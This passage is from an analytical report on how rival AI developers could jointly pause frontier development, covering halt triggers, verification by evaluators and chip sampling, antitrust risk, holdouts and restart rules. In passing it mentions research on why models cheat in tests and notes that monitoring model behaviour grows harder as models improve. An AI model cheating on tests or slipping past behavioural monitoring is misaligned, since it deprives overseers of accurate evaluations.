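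The 1963 treaty and the Shenzhen talks suggest that states, like companies, find it easier to accept measures that leave their competitive position unchanged. States could have several reasons for this, only some of which apply to companies.

A company that halts alone loses revenue and a chance to win the AI race. A government could compensate its companies for lost revenue, but no payment would protect it from a rival that had gained a military advantage. Paying a government to halt is therefore less likely to work than giving it good evidence that its rival has stopped. Companies that distrust each other can also ask a government to police an agreement between them, but governments have no higher authority to do this for them.

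Governments also do not always prefer safeguards. Safeguards cost companies money and slow them down, but they can reduce a government's control over its own weapons or surveillance. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits because they restricted what the armed forces could do, so making them cheaper would not have satisfied it. Governments may be more willing to require safeguards that protect the public from companies than to accept safeguards that protect the public from governments.

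The test moratorium also suggests that states can sustain longer halts than companies have so far. It lasted about eight times as long as Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos, the longest completed company halt of 2026. But the three governments could detect most significant violations, whereas neither the United States nor China can yet reliably detect a secret training run in the other's data centres.

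## What would let rival companies stop together?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits on AI development that their rivals would share, but no frontier developer has bound itself to halt when the others do. To stop together, rivals would have to agree on what triggers the halt and which work stops. They would also need a way to check that the others have stopped, a plan for companies that refuse to join, some assurance that the agreement is legal, and rules for restarting.

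### A promise that depends on rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic called in *When AI builds itself* for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development worldwide. It proposed systems that would let developers confirm that others had stopped and prevent any developer from secretly pulling ahead. If such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

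This is a prediction about Anthropic's own behaviour, and it depends on systems nobody has built. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

If every company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, they all keep working. They could avoid this by signing a pledge that takes effect on a set date, but only if enough named rivals have signed by then. A company that doubted its rivals could sign without committing to halt alone, though it would still have to trust them to comply after the date.

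A pledge to stop that requires every company's signature gives each company a veto. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing, there is a 33% chance that all five sign and a 74% chance that at least four do. Requiring only four signatures makes the pledge much more likely to take effect, but one rival may keep working.

### What the companies have offered

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, and he committed Anthropic only to the first. First, each frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, which he calls the key to verifying any promise about pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

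Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto Romero reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

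On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment.

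NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so nobody could yet show that a company had broken it.

The table separates what each company has promised to do from what its leaders have supported. It leaves out the White House accord, which all five companies signed.

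| Company | Has committed itself to | Has only proposed or endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, its pretraining delay, its 14-day wait | A verified joint pause, shared limits on progress, a federal law |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, publishing a measure of its models' progress | Shared thresholds, limits on superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Pacing in general |
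| xAI | Nothing specific | Pacing in general |
| Meta | Nothing specific | Its chief executive responded without endorsing the plan |

### What would trigger a halt?

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so a lower score is better. But the score also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage an overall probability of one in 2^300, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. The first model's perplexity is 2^3, or 8, and the second's is 2^2, or 4, even though they predicted the passage equally well.

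Developers could fix this by measuring perplexity per character on the same unpublished text. A harder problem is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges in comments reported by InfoCom. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a company's model much better at cyberattacks without the model crossing a perplexity threshold, so the other evaluations would have to catch that improvement.

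OpenAI's first threshold would be whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Further work would therefore depend on having a safety measure in place. The proposal builds on limits that Pachocki suggested in an essay of 22 November, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

A capability threshold stops the leading company first. Companies below the threshold can keep working and catch up while the leader waits, so the leader has the most reason to resist a threshold. A common date would stop every company at once, but it might have little to do with when the models become dangerous.

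### What would have to stop?

A halt to pretraining alone lets a lot of other work continue. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in notes to his November essay that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay. Suppose a training run would take 20 weeks, and small experiments during a six-week halt reveal a way to do it with 10% less computing power. The run then takes 18 weeks, so the company recovers two of the six lost weeks.

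Companies could agree to stop all research that makes models more capable, but they would have to decide which research counts. For example, studying why a model cheats in tests may make the model both safer and more useful. Companies could instead agree to withhold only releases, as Musk suggested. Rivals could easily see whether a company was complying, but research and internal use would continue.

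### Could rivals check?

Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The chips have many ordinary uses, and anyone who kept training in secret could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites, as evidence that verification is possible. But it adds that such arrangements took decades to build.

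Embedded evaluators could compare a company's training schedule with its computing records and question its staff. With full access to those records, they could find small experiments as well as large runs, but they would miss work on machines the company rented without telling them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed, it could in principle tell each one whether the other had stopped, without revealing technical secrets.

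Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a model, are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. In a joint halt, the threat that rivals will resume work could also serve as a penalty. But evaluators would need permission to report a breach before the cheating company had gained much of a lead.

Inspectors could also monitor computing use by checking what a random sample of chips was doing. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If small experiments used only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 6%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, which is enough for useful research.

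Even this assumes that inspectors know about every chip and can recognise forbidden work. Reinforcement learning would be particularly hard to recognise, because much of it consists of running a model on tasks, which companies also do to serve customers.

A government could bring the companies together, collect records from chip sellers and data centres, and punish false reports. It would have less success with foreign companies, and it would need inspectors to catch a domestic company that lied.

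| Mechanism | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge conditional on named rivals | Who has signed | Secret breaches, companies not named |
| Shared capability threshold | Tested models that score above it | Small-scale research, untested models, abilities the tests overlook |
| Embedded evaluators | Large and small jobs in the records they can see | Undisclosed machines, companies that refuse access |
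| Monitoring of computing use | Large runs on known chips | Most small experiments, unregistered chips |
| Government convenor | Chip sales and whatever else companies must report | False reports it does not inspect, most foreign work |

Most of these mechanisms are weakest at verifying small-scale research, so a joint halt to large pretraining runs is easier to verify than a halt to AI progress. Companies that agreed to halt only large runs would have to expect some progress to continue.

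### Companies that refuse to join

Companies that halt together can wait only until outsiders catch up. Suppose the members are six months ahead of the strongest company outside the agreement. That company would catch up in six months at the members' earlier pace, or in four months at one and a half times that pace. The members could reserve the right to resume when an outsider passes an agreed threshold, but then the outsider's progress would determine when the halt ended.

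According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, justified staying out by arguing that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour. This argument is more persuasive for harms to customers than for harms to other people.

Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace development among American companies because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. For other countries, he describes a series of increasingly difficult agreements. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the most feasible would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argues that a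 country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which is most plausible if its rivals slow down too.

### When is an agreement to stop illegal?

An American company may normally delay its own product, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to restrict output are among the most suspect. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact among developers to pace their work could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

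Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

Lawyers disagree about whether a halt could pass this test. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and are lawful as "ancillary restraints", which are restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, and should have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with later releases as a consequence. By that reasoning, a plan to hold models until they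 pass a jointly developed monitoring test would be easier to defend than a bare promise to stop for six months.

Agreements on safety measures can also be illegal if they limit how much companies do. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean emissions better than the law required. A shared AI standard would carry less legal risk if it set a minimum and left each company free to do more.

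The companies' public statements have already led to a lawsuit. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI. Similar behaviour doesn't prove an agreement, but a pledge to stop if rivals do could make one easier to allege, because it reassures competitors and also sounds like an offer to collude. An analysis of Anthropic's June pledge, published on the legal website Lawfare, says a coordinated pause presents the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form".

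Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver just to talk about safety.

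Existing antitrust exemptions offer limited help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and can reduce the damages that members owe. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as an agreement to halt would.

Current and former officials have been sceptical of a new antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law already leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter,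 who led the division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports.

These reassurances apply more clearly to safety measures than to halts. Under a 2014 government statement, companies can share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

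Companies can reduce the antitrust uncertainty by describing a specific plan to the Justice Department, which can say whether it intends to challenge the plan. Private plaintiffs could still sue. A law that ordered every frontier developer to halt would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals. American companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argues that safety talks can proceed without one.

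### Agreeing how to restart

Anthropic recognises in its June proposal that a credible pause needs rules for what would end it and who would decide. If each company may resume when it is satisfied with its own safeguards, the most impatient company ends the halt for everyone. If all must agree, a company that has fallen behind can prolong the halt while it catches up through small-scale research. An outside judge could avoid both problems, but only if the companies agree on the standard before they know which of them will meet it first.

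Companies could also spend the halt buying chips and planning larger training runs, then race faster when it ended. When the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, the Soviet Union was much better prepared to resume testing than the United States. Requiring notice before a restart would reduce the advantage of preparing secretly, and a temporary limit on the size of new training runs would prevent a sudden jump in their size.

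### Should companies pace, stop or carry on?

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks they need to slow down enough to do that. In September he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and his case for slowing down depends on his estimate that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

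Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that it would be good to have the option of a temporary pause. He could mean that a pause is infeasible until rivals can verify it, but this doesn't explain why a pause would be undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz also thinks China is less able to advance frontier AI than Amodei fears, which would leave more time for an American halt.

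People who want a full stop, such as Lifland, reject the idea that a year or two is enough to solve alignment. If it will take much longer, pacing only postpones the disaster. Other critics doubt the danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who says "I don't really see the cause for concern" and sees AI-written code as evidence that the technology is helpful. On his view, even a perfectly verified halt would give up benefits for little in return.

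Another group suspects that the leading companies want to restrain their rivals. Cohere's Gomez wrote that a small group of companies must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative argues that only established companies could bear the burdens of Amodei's plan. This objection is about who would bear the burdens of a halt, so it could be right about a badly designed one even if the danger is real.

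In comments archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei replies that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would hold back the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. A capability threshold set at the leaders' level would work this way at first, and it would shrink their lead. But a challenger that reached the threshold would also have to stop, so it could catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI but not overtake them.
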